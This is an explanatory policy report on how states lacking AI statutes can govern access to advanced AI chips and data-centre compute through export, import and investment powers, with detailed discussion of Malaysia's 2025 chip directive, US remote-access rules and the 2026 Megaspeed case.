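# How states without an AI law can govern access to advanced computing power

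## Compute access and the powers a state already has

Compute is the computing power that firms and researchers use to train and run AI systems. For advanced AI, most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), built for AI calculations. Developing a large AI model takes thousands of these chips at once, so a government that can influence who gets them can influence who builds advanced AI and on what terms.

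Many states have no AI law, including several that host large data centres. They still issue export permits, review foreign takeovers, approve buildings and grid connections, grant tax breaks, regulate personal data and buy computing services. A legal or financial power is a lever if it can change who gets compute or how they use it. Its trigger is the event that makes it apply, such as an export or a share purchase. How far these levers reach depends first on how people obtain compute.

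### Chips, data centres and cloud providers

In training, a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but popular services have a great many users. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI compute was already used for inference.

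Large-scale work of both kinds takes place in data centres, buildings that supply the chips with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. The chips use a lot of electricity. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, lists a maximum draw of 700 watts for one version of its H100, a widely used chip from 2022. Ten thousand of them can draw seven megawatts, not including the power needed for cooling.

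Few AI developers own all the computing power they use. Cloud providers rent out computing power over a network. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominated that market outside China, and most developers of large models belonged to or partnered with one of them.

### Three ways to get compute

Compute access covers both chips a firm owns and chips it rents. A firm can install its own chips in its own building or in someone else's. The second arrangement is called colocation, and the landlord provides the space, power and cooling. A firm can also rent time on a cloud provider's chips, possibly from another continent.

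| Way of getting compute | Who owns the chips | Who runs the building | Who decides what the chips do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The user | The user | The user |
| Colocation | The user | A landlord | The user |
| Remote rental | A cloud provider | The provider or its landlord | The customer, within the provider's terms |

Sastry and colleagues observe that whoever possesses a chip can generally keep others from using it, if only by unplugging it from the network or the power supply. In colocation, that ability is split between the tenant, who controls the machines and their software, and the landlord, who controls the electricity. The landlord can shut the tenant down but may have little idea what the tenant is computing.

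Suppose a distributor imports 2,000 chips and sells them to a local company, which places them in a landlord's data centre and rents them to a customer abroad. The customs authority deals with the distributor, and the planning authority and the electricity utility deal with the landlord. If a foreign investor buys into the local company, an investment-screening office may deal with that investor. None of these bodies has dealt with the customer, the only party using the chips for AI, because the customer has received no goods, bought no shares and built nothing. To learn who the customer is, the state has to make one of the other parties find out and report it, usually as a condition of something that party needs.

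American export officials have taken roughly this course. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for licences to send certain AI chips to China and Macau. An exporter applying for a licence must list remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in, any of eight places, including China, Iran and Russia. The firm that receives the chips must screen its own customers. The rule therefore reaches both the recipient and the remote users through the exporter. This route is unavailable where no chip is being exported, but a further US rule of November 2026 addresses that gap for some Chinese customers of data centres abroad.

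Timing is a related difficulty, because a chip crosses a border once and then works for years. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis from a Washington think tank, developers have used recent generations of AI chips to train leading models for about four years on average. A chip's rental customers can change many times in that period. A power that operates only at the border lets the state check only the chip's first recipient, and only once, unless the permit carries conditions that still apply after the crossing.

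### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

Any rule about powerful chips needs a way of telling which chips are powerful. The measure in US export rules is total processing performance, or TPP. Its definition appears in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (A × B + C). Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the larger of the two numbers the chip multiplies. The formula includes it because chips work faster on shorter numbers, at some loss of accuracy. Without it, a chip would appear to double in power when its user switched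 from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

The H100 makes a convenient example. NVIDIA gives the version for large servers a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk. The asterisk matters: as the datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains, starred speeds assume "sparsity", a technique for skipping calculations that involve zeros, and the speed without it is half as high. The US rule counts only the speed without sparsity. The manufacturer's figure already includes the factor of 2, so the sum is short:

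1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The 8-bit figure gives the same result, since 3,958 ÷ 2 × 8 is also 15,832. On 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for precise simulation, the chip reaches 67 trillion operations per second. That figure has no asterisk, so it isn't halved, and 67 × 64 gives only 4,288. When a chip's results differ, the highest one counts, which here is 15,832.

That choice determines the outcome here, because the main threshold in the 2023 rule is a TPP of 4,800 and the H100 has more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 can also come under control if its performance per square millimetre is high enough. IFP presumably means this lower threshold when it says the H100 is almost ten times over the limit. The 2026 rule on China also uses TPP, but chips below 21,000 can qualify for case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial.

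TPP measures only the peak speed of a single chip. NVIDIA's H200 has the same processor as its predecessor, the H100, but more and faster memory, which makes it better at inference with about the same TPP. For this reason, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a limit on memory bandwidth alongside the TPP limit in 2026. TPP also does not show how many chips someone has or what they are doing with them. However, it is a public number that anyone can calculate from a datasheet. A state with no AI law could write it into a customs form, a grant agreement or a planning condition now, provided the power it is using allows such a condition.

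### The case for governing compute

Sastry and colleagues gave the fullest early statement of the idea that governments might steer AI through its hardware, though the idea predates their 2024 paper. The nineteen authors came from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, and they did not all endorse every proposal. They begin by comparing the three inputs to AI development, which are data, algorithms and compute. Published data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and while one person is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can.

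Four properties are supposed to follow from this. First, compute is *detectable*, since a large AI data centre can cover several football fields, draw over 100 megawatts and cost billions of dollars. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 140 data centres of that power class in 2023. Such a project also needs permits and an allocation of electricity, so officials hear of it before it is built. It is harder to find out what happens inside the building. Sastry and colleagues concede that a satellite image cannot distinguish AI work from other computing, and that the operator would have to monitor and report it.

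Compute is *excludable*, because the holder of a chip can refuse access to it. It is also *quantifiable*, because officials can count chips, look up their speeds and set thresholds. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required American developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand H100 chips working on 16-bit numbers at their theoretical peak would need about 117 days to perform that many operations, and longer in practice, since no cluster sustains its peak. The order based this requirement on a power the government already had, under the Defense Production Act of 1950. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

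The fourth property is *supply chain concentration*, which is less useful to most of the states in question. Very few firms make advanced AI chips or the tools for making them. In the figures Sastry and colleagues collected, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the more advanced chips in 2020, the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC depends on, and NVIDIA had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs. This concentration helps a government with jurisdiction over one of these firms. For Malaysia or Brazil it is closer to a disadvantage, because a foreign government may decide which chips they can get. Such a state can find the data centres on its own soil, count the chips in them and order their power cut, but it has no comparable control over the factories.

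The paper names three ways a government could use all this. One is *visibility*, which means knowing who has large amounts of compute and, as far as possible, what for. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), a shorter restatement by three of the same authors, points out that data centre operators already know how many chips a customer uses, of which type and when, and how much internet traffic passes through them. An operator might be able to tell training from inference without opening a customer's files, because inference for the public needs constant traffic, whereas training mostly reads data stored on site.

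*Allocation* means changing who gets compute. Public research clusters and subsidised cloud credits give some users more, while export controls cut others off. Credits are quicker to set up than a public cluster because they need no new institution, but they strengthen the large cloud providers, which are likely to be foreign for any country other than the US or China. *Enforcement* means using compute to make people follow rules about AI. In the simplest case, a state withholds chips from those who break the rules. The paper also describes more ambitious methods, such as chips that can connect at high speed to only a small number of others, which would make them useless for the largest training runs. No such chips existed in 2024.

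There are serious objections to governing AI through compute. Compute is only a proxy for what an AI system can do. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human expert, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what Heim and colleagues attribute to models like GPT-4. A dangerous model trained with that little compute would fall below any threshold set for the largest models. Thresholds also become outdated as computing gets cheaper. In benchmark results from April 2026 that NVIDIA quotes, the company's B200 chip produced text for about two cents per million tokens (fragments of words), against nine cents for the older H100, though the two tests used different software, which may explain some of the gain. And a state that can monitor and ration compute can abuse that power to spy on companies and citizens or to favour its friends.

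Heim and colleagues answer the point about ageing by distinguishing absolute from relative capability. A given level of performance becomes cheaper every year, but as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the best ones will come from a few actors with very large clusters, and those remain governable. That seems right, but it doesn't address capabilities that are dangerous at a fixed level and that many people can eventually afford. To guard against abuse, they want governments to leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, protect privacy by technical means, and provide for judicial review.

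The advice to leave small users alone is harder to follow with existing powers than with a purpose-built law. A new statute can include a compute threshold, while a building permit applies to a bank's servers and an AI cluster alike. Officials can use megawatts as a proxy for chips, but they will then also cover ordinary cloud computing.

### What counts as an AI law, and who lacks one

AI-specific legislation here means a statute whose main subject is AI systems or models, as opposed to a general law that officials apply to them. A trade directive that requires a permit to export AI chips, such as the one Malaysia issued in 2025, falls outside this definition, even though it mentions AI and was written because of AI. It is an order under a general trade statute rather than a statute itself, and its subject is goods that leave the country, whatever the buyer does with them.

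The American chip rules are a harder case for the second reason. The 2023 rule lists "neural processors" among the goods it covers. The 2026 rule uses the term "AI commodities" and makes licences depend on how the recipient manages its customers' access for model training and inference, which comes close to regulating the use of AI. But its legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a statute about exports in general, so under the definition the rule still applies an old power to a new target.

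A statute that dealt only with AI chips would be harder to classify. It would not count as AI-specific, because its subject would be hardware. Such a law is still best left out, because a legislature would have had to pass it and so it would not be a power the state already had.

Malaysia has no AI-specific statute as of December 2026, but it is drafting one. The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026) reported in July that the AI Governance Bill would regulate AI systems and those who develop and deploy them. In September the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, promised to bring the bill to parliament by the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). On 24 November he said the bill would include a system for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response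 mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). None of these reported provisions concerns access to chips, so Malaysia could well pass the bill and continue to govern compute through trade permits.

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute either, and its government has relied on policy. The Global Network Initiative's *“Soft” Governance in AI Infrastructure* gives the example of AI Growth Zones, which ministers created without a dedicated law and which are meant to speed up the building of data centres. The United States has no federal statute that regulates AI systems in general, although individual states do have AI laws. Congress passed a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act in 2020, but it organises federal research and places no duties on the firms that build or run models.

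The latest firm information on India, Australia, Singapore and Brazil is older. In government guidelines from November 2025, India preferred existing laws to a new AI act, as did Australia in its national plan the following month. Singapore was relying on voluntary frameworks. Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not approved it by the end of 2025. Any of the four could have legislated during 2026, most likely Brazil, so its place in this group is provisional.

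### Four questions to ask of any lever

Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" for anyone with the authority to change rules, from legislators to company executives. That breadth suits a general theory, but a minister in a state without an AI law has a narrower problem. Officials there can do only what an existing statute, contract or budget permits, and only when the circumstances for using that authority arise. Four questions help identify these limits, and the American licensing rule of January 2026 can illustrate them.

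The event that triggers a power determines who has to deal with the state, and it usually leaves out remote customers. Under the January rule, the trigger is an application to export chips of a certain class to China or Macau. A data centre that already has its chips makes no such application.

What a state may demand depends on which power it uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test each shipment, though the laboratory may test only a sample. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The recipient must take security measures and screen its users. Other powers allow much less. For example, an official who may consider only noise and water use cannot ask for a customer list.

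Here the state learns the chip's specifications, the number of units already shipped in the United States, and the names of certain remote users. A power can impose strict demands yet give the state little information. A flat ban, for example, stops lawful sales but provides no data about buyers. A state may also require a firm to file reports that officials have no grounds to act on.

*How does the state punish refusal?* An exporter who will not supply the certifications again faces a presumption of denial. The agency can withhold the licence without going to court or proving harm. Permits, grants and tax breaks usually work the same way, and they give the state the most leverage before it grants them. Once the chips are running in a finished building, officials need a condition they can still enforce, a licence they can revoke or a fine large enough to matter to a company that has spent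 billions.

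## Export and customs law

Chips are goods, and every state already controls goods at its borders, so trade law is the obvious place for a government without an AI law to begin. A customs officer can hold a shipment of servers without knowing anything about the models its buyer wants to train. But most countries wrote their strategic trade laws to stop dangerous goods from leaving, whereas these chips often arrive legally, stay in the country and are used remotely by customers abroad. Malaysia publicly faced this problem in November 2026.

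### Lists, permits and the catch-all

Export-control laws differ in detail but share a few elements. The government publishes a list of sensitive goods, and exporters need a permit to send them abroad, whatever the buyer's intended use. A separate list names recipients whom exporters may not supply, or may supply only with special permission. A catch-all control covers unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects that they will serve a harmful purpose. Governments want this power because almost anything can be used in a weapon. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI), which runs the country's export controls, applied its catch-all control to ball bearings in December 2024, according to MITI's *Announcements* (2025).

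These controls are based on Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010. The main powers appear in the *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), the version that went before parliament. Parliament amended the Act in 2017, so the bill shows the Act's structure but not all of its current wording.

| Power | Trigger | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic items (sections 7 and 9) | Export, transhipment or transit of an item on the minister's list | Require a permit for every shipment |
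| Named end-users (sections 8 and 9) | The same movements, of listed or unlisted goods, to a recipient the minister has named | Require a special permit, or ban the shipment |
| Technical assistance (section 10) | Help intended for a weapons programme, given inside or outside Malaysia | Prosecute |
| Catch-all (section 12) | A planned shipment of unlisted goods that will or may serve a weapons programme | Require 30 days' notice, then allow the shipment, refuse it or require a permit |

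The bill defines export as taking goods out of Malaysia or sending technology abroad by any means. Transit means bringing in goods that are due to leave again, whether or not they are unloaded. Transhipment means unloading goods from the ship, aircraft or lorry that brought them and loading them for the onward journey, under a single set of shipping documents. Import is not among the controlled movements, so the Act has no permit for a firm that brings a chip into Malaysia and keeps it there.

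Where the Act does require a permit, the applicant must file a statement of end use. Officials can call for more documents, attach whatever conditions they think appropriate and change those conditions later, after giving the holder a hearing. They can revoke the permit for a breach or on grounds of national interest, and no court may question the minister's view of what the national interest is. The holder must also keep a register that officers can inspect. Listing a type of chip would give the state information and continuing power over the exporter, but Malaysia chose the catch-all instead.

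### The directive of July 2025

The Strategic Trade Controller, the official who administers the Act, issued MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) on 14 July 2025. Its technical annex adopts the American TPP thresholds, including the main one of 4,800. The lower threshold of 1,600 applies only to chips with a performance density, or TPP per square millimetre, of at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 therefore qualifies if its area is no more than about 270 square millimetres:

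1,600 ÷ 5.92 ≈ 270

A lower band covers some weaker or less dense chips. Chips are exempt if they are neither designed nor marketed for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800, which excludes much consumer hardware. The annex also covers computers that contain a qualifying chip, so an exporter can't avoid the Directive by shipping complete servers. The H100 falls well within the Directive's scope. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that the Directive is not limited to American products, so comparable chips from any country are covered too.

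Anyone who plans to export, tranship or bring in transit such a chip must notify MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days ahead if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that the chip is for a "restricted activity". If the secretariat allows the shipment, the exporter must still apply for a permit. The application must include the manufacturer's export classification and a re-export licence from the country of origin, so a Malaysian permit can depend on an American licence.

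MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* gives maximum penalties of ten years in prison and a RM10 million fine for a person who knowingly breaks the rule, and a fine of RM20 million (about US$5 million) for a company. For an unintentional breach, a person can face up to five years in prison and a company a fine of up to RM10 million. The 2017 amendments changed these figures from minimum penalties to maximums, according to slides from MITI's *Strategic Trade Act (Amendment) 2017 Townhall*. Freight forwarders are also liable, and MITI invited them to an October 2025 workshop on the Directive, run with a US State Department export-control programme.

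### Why an ordinary shipment may need no notice

Suppose a Malaysian distributor sells 50 servers with H100 chips to a cloud provider in a neighbouring country, which will rent them to companies that build shopping assistants. The law applies to the sale in this order:

1. The servers contain chips above the threshold, so they are goods of the kind the Directive describes.
2. They are leaving Malaysia, so the sale involves an export.
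3. AI chips are not on the strategic items list as such. Unless these servers match some other entry on it, the general duty to get a permit does not apply, and only section 12 remains.
4. Section 12 concerns restricted activities. These are activities that support weapons of mass destruction or the systems that deliver them, and transactions with people engaged in such activities. Shopping assistants are neither.
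5. The distributor has no knowledge of a weapons use and no reasonable grounds to suspect one. It therefore has no duty to give notice, and commits no offence by shipping without it.

Under the fourth step, the words about transactions make a buyer that works on nuclear missiles a restricted customer, even if it wants these particular servers for its payroll. But the definition does not cover ordinary military use, mass surveillance, hacking or the training of a very large model by a foreign competitor. Japan has gone further than Malaysia. It tightened its catch-all controls for conventional weapons in 2025, and Baker McKenzie lists integrated circuits among the goods affected.

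Two law firms read the Directive narrowly. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes from a plain reading that an exporter who neither knows nor suspects a weapons use need not notify anyone. Baker McKenzie was unsure whether MITI would scrutinize sales for other purposes more closely, including those to Chinese technology companies for AI applications.

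The ministry, however, has described a much broader rule. On the day of issue, it said that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips would need a permit, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*. The guideline is similarly broad. Exporters are to fill in an assessment form if their product meets the technical specification, or if they can't tell whether it does, and the instructions for this step do not mention weapons. The form asks for the end-user's name and country, the number of chips, the intended use and whether the end-user is a military body. If everyone filed it, MITI would learn a good deal about ordinary trade.

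The ministry's best legal argument is that the Directive informs the whole industry at once, so nobody can plead ignorance. In Malaysia's bill, the duty to give notice also arises when an official informs a person that an unlisted item "will or may be used" for a restricted activity, and the Directive, which is addressed to all exporters, describes advanced AI chips as items that may be used this way. But the paragraph that imposes the duty mentions only knowledge and reasonable suspicion. A court deciding whether to imprison someone would probably hold the ministry to those words, and a guideline can't create an offence that the statute lacks.

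The narrow reading therefore looks stronger, but a careful exporter may file anyway, because filing requires only some paperwork and a month's wait, while not filing risks a possible fine of RM20 million. As long as firms reason this way and nobody takes the matter to court, the Directive covers more shipments in practice than its wording supports.

Malaysia could close this gap without a new statute. Section 7 allows the minister to add any item to the strategic list by an order in the government gazette. Every export of a listed chip would then need a permit, whatever the exporter knew about its use. MITI announced in July 2025 that it was reviewing whether to do this. A year later, the World Trade Organization's record of Malaysia's notification, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), still described AI chips as unlisted. The last amendment to the list shown in MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010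 and Subsidiary Legislations* dates from June 2025, a month before the Directive. Listing would burden a country that earns much of its income from assembling and exporting electronics, since each shipment would need approval. It would also raise the question of how far ministers may use a weapons statute for other purposes.

### Chips that never leave

Listing would not restrict the use of chips inside Malaysia. When a data centre imports a server and rents it to a company in Shanghai, the server stays in the country and only data crosses the border, so no goods are exported.

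The Act defines export to include sending technology abroad, and technology to include software and technical data, so a trained AI model sent to a customer overseas might count as technology. But the Directive lists only hardware, so officials would need to find the model on the strategic items list or show a link to weapons. The ban on technical assistance applies both inside and outside Malaysia, but the bill defines assistance as covering instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting, and renting out machine time fits that definition poorly. The assistance must also be intended for a weapons programme, so the ban would not cover work on an online retailer's recommendation system.

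A server can therefore fall outside the Act while it runs in Johor, the southern state where much of the industry has settled, and fall under it once someone loads it onto a lorry bound for the border. To enforce even the export rule, officials need to know which chips arrived and whether they are still there. The Act gives them registers of permit holders, but these omit importers that never export.

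### November 2026

Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated NVIDIA chips in a Johor data centre for the Chinese company Alibaba (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*). By then, American and Singaporean authorities were investigating Megaspeed over the alleged diversion of NVIDIA chips to China. Megaspeed has said that it takes its obligations under US export law extremely seriously.

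On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told reporters that Malaysia had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. If the firm was buying GPUs for its own use in data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). This was a sound reading of the Strategic Trade Act. The same reading would have applied if Speedmatrix ran the chips for a foreign client, since the Act does not distinguish between an owner's own work and work for a tenant or customer.

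Johari announced on the same day that the government was considering a law to monitor data centre operations, including their use of high-performance chips. Companies applying to build data centres would have to disclose who operates them, where they are and how many GPUs they will bring in. He said the aim was to ensure that chips under US restrictions enter Malaysia for domestic use and not for re-export. A GPU count would serve that aim well, because a company that declares 5,000 GPUs would have to account for the missing 1,000 if inspectors later found only 4,000. The count would not show who rents the remaining 4,000. For that, the law would also have to require companies to identify their customers, which Johari did not mention.

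MITI was already preparing a smaller reform, and in January 2025 it consulted industry on amendments to the Strategic Trade Act. According to *Malaysia*, Baker McKenzie's note on the proposals, officers would get stronger powers to check whether goods are strategic or unlisted items, including by examining documents and digital data. These powers would help officers trace hardware, but the Act would still concern movements out of the country.

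The day after Johari's remark, MITI said that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. It said it was working with the customs department to determine whether the companies had re-exported any of the chips they imported, and whether those transactions complied with the rules, as AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports. This position is consistent with the Act, though it looks like a reversal, because re-export is the only part of the affair that the Act could cover. Lenders pulled back before the question was settled, and banking executives told Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres in Malaysia had stalled.

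The US then announced its rule on data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies. Johari responded on 18 November that Malaysian operators should comply, which AsiaOne changed to "must comply" in its headline, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once the US formally communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The next day, a deputy minister told parliament that customs and other enforcement agencies would help review chip shipments for illegal re-exports, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

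On 23 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related firms on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. American companies now need a licence to deal with them and can expect a refusal (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). The American notice placed three of the seven firms in Malaysia. MITI corrected this to two, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, because the third, PT Megaspeed International, is Indonesian and neither runs nor rents a data centre in Malaysia.

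### Did MIDA advise or order?

MITI announced its response on 24 November. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), the agency that promotes and approves investment, would notify data centre operators of the listing and tell them not to host the seven firms, lease them space or provide them with services. The press disagreed about how strong this was:

- Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026) has "orders" in its headline, but its text refers only to a notice that MIDA "will issue".
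- The Star's *Malaysia tells data centres to cut off firms on US blacklist* (2026) has "tells" in the headline and "will advise" in the summary.
- In Malay, Bakri (2026), in *Elak beri sewa ruang kepada tujuh syarikat disenarai hitam AS*, wrote that operators were "dinasihatkan", or advised.
- Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms* used both "advises" and "urged".

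Part of the explanation is that these reports describe a notice MIDA had not yet sent, so they rely on the ministry's announcement rather than the notice's wording. Most of them, including Tan's, describe the notice as advice. The ministry did promise action against anyone who had broken the law, but ignoring MIDA's advice is different from breaking the law.

The Strategic Trade Act offers little support for an order. The minister could name the seven firms as prohibited end-users, which would ban exports and transit shipments to them but would not stop a landlord in Johor from leasing them a hall of server racks. The Controller can issue directives on export screening, but a lease is not an export. MIDA might have more power through the conditions attached to an operator's approval or tax relief, but Malaysian trade law would not stop an operator without such a condition from keeping its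 tenant. The notice is best treated as advice unless its text cites some other power.

Operators still have a strong reason to follow Malaysia's advice, mainly because of what the US government might do. They need American chips, and an operator that serves a blacklisted customer may make its own suppliers nervous. MITI had warned companies in July 2025 about secondary sanctions, which are penalties that one state imposes on foreigners for dealing with its targets. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes a property consultant in Johor who expected projects to struggle for funding if they rely on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply with US rules.

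### Singapore: prosecuting a false statement

The catch-all in Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act is also tied to weapons of mass destruction. When Singaporean authorities acted over AI servers in early 2025, they relied on ordinary criminal law. Police and customs officers searched 22 locations and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation, alleging that the men had misled suppliers about who would end up using the servers. The cases involved servers worth about US$390 million.

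Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the American companies Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to firms in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. He said the servers might contain NVIDIA chips. Authorities were still investigating whether Malaysia was the final destination. Ministers also said that Singapore has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but would act against deception under its own law.

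Fraud law has some advantages over a catch-all control. Prosecutors don't have to connect the servers with a weapon, and the offence can be complete before anything reaches a port. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Police can also seize documents and question witnesses, which gives them far more information than an export form. But fraud law applies only after someone has lied. A company that truthfully tells its supplier it will rent chips to customers in China has deceived nobody. The law also depends on the supplier having asked who will use the servers, which suppliers of AI servers do largely because American rules require it.

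Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed when the United States blacklisted the company. An investigation is weaker evidence than a conviction, and it does not show that Singaporean law covers renting chips to foreign customers.

### India: permission to import

India has used import controls, which Malaysia's Act omits. In August 2023 its Directorate General of Foreign Trade restricted imports of laptops, tablets, certain other small computers and servers, so that importers would need an authorisation under the Foreign Trade (Development and Regulation) Act of 1992. The government cited the need for trusted hardware and less dependence on imports; AI was not the reason. After manufacturers and the US government objected, it postponed the measure and in October 2023 introduced a lighter online system, in which companies obtain authorisation for a stated quantity and value of imports. It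 was still issuing authorisations for 2025.

An import authorisation covers the chips that an export law misses. A country that doesn't make its own AI chips has to import them, so every server in its data centres crosses the border at least once. Officials can learn who is importing servers, and how many, before they arrive, without having to suspect anything about how they will be used. A state that wanted to govern compute could ask importers for the chips' total processing performance (TPP) and the data centre's address, and could allow further imports only if the reports on earlier ones were accurate.

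India's system does not single out AI servers, because it follows customs categories based on type of computer, not computing power. It was also designed to monitor trade without interrupting it, so it offers little evidence of what would happen if a government began refusing imports of AI servers. A strict version could drive data centres to a neighbouring country with easier rules. Like any border check, an import authorisation identifies only the first recipient unless it carries a continuing duty to report.

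Malaysia has a comparable power in section 31 of its Customs Act 1967, which lets the finance minister prohibit the import of any class of goods, absolutely or on conditions, by an order in the gazette. Malaysia already uses such orders to require import licences for many products. An order covering AI servers could require importers to declare how many GPUs they are bringing in and where they will install them, which is much of the information Johari wanted from his new law. The order would apply only to future shipments, not to the chips already running in Johor.

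## Chips that another state still controls

The United States claims authority over certain goods, including advanced AI chips, wherever they are and long after the manufacturer has sold them. An operator in Johor, Malaysia, may therefore need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency in the US Commerce Department, even if it has every Malaysian approval.

### Law that travels with the chip

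US export law still applies after goods leave the United States. It covers re-exports, which move goods from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change the user or use of the goods within a single foreign country. A distributor in Penang that sells H100 servers to a data centre in Johor may therefore need an American licence, even though Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act does not apply to the sale.

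Many of these chips have never been in the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and other Asian firms build them into servers. The United States claims control over them through the foreign direct product rule. This rule can apply US export law to a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. Since advanced chip factories depend on American tools, the rule covers nearly the whole supply. In 2020 the United States extended it to chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

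States that buy Chinese chips can still face US restrictions. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend 910 chips without authorisation might be breaking US law, because the chips were probably made with American technology. The same month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Ascend chips, and the government distanced itself from the announcement within days.

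For years, however, this law did not cover renting chips. The Bureau concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could lawfully rent one in Johor. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap.

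### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes the supply of chips depend on who will rent them, without declaring that renting out a chip is an export. It does this through an end-use control, a trade rule based on what goods will be used for. The controlled use is running a data centre that gives a large amount of compute to certain foreign companies. Malaysia could not copy this method under its catch-all control, which covers only weapons uses.

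The rule also adds a licence that depends on the country of destination. The two requirements overlap but have different exceptions.

| | Data-centre licence | Five-country licence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Supplying advanced chips while knowing that a data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to covered companies | Supplying advanced chips to, or transferring them within, a listed country |
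| Where it applies | Anywhere in the world | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| Whose identity matters | The remote customer | The recipient of the chips |
| Main exception | Commercial recommender systems | Recipients with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States |

A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. China is on that list, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company is covered. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter gains little by not asking who the tenants are. The Bureau will review applications for the data-centre licence case by case.

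The Bureau exempts recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see in online shops and on social media, because it thinks they pose less of a security threat. This exemption could be hard to enforce, since the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day.

The exclusion for American companies covers only the five-country licence. An American cloud provider in Malaysia can receive chips without that licence if the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). If the provider then rents enough of those chips to a Chinese customer, the data-centre licence applies to it as it would to anyone else.

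The rule also applies to chips already in place. If a data centre later begins to serve covered companies above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if they took no part in the original export. A data centre that was providing such services before the rule was published has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

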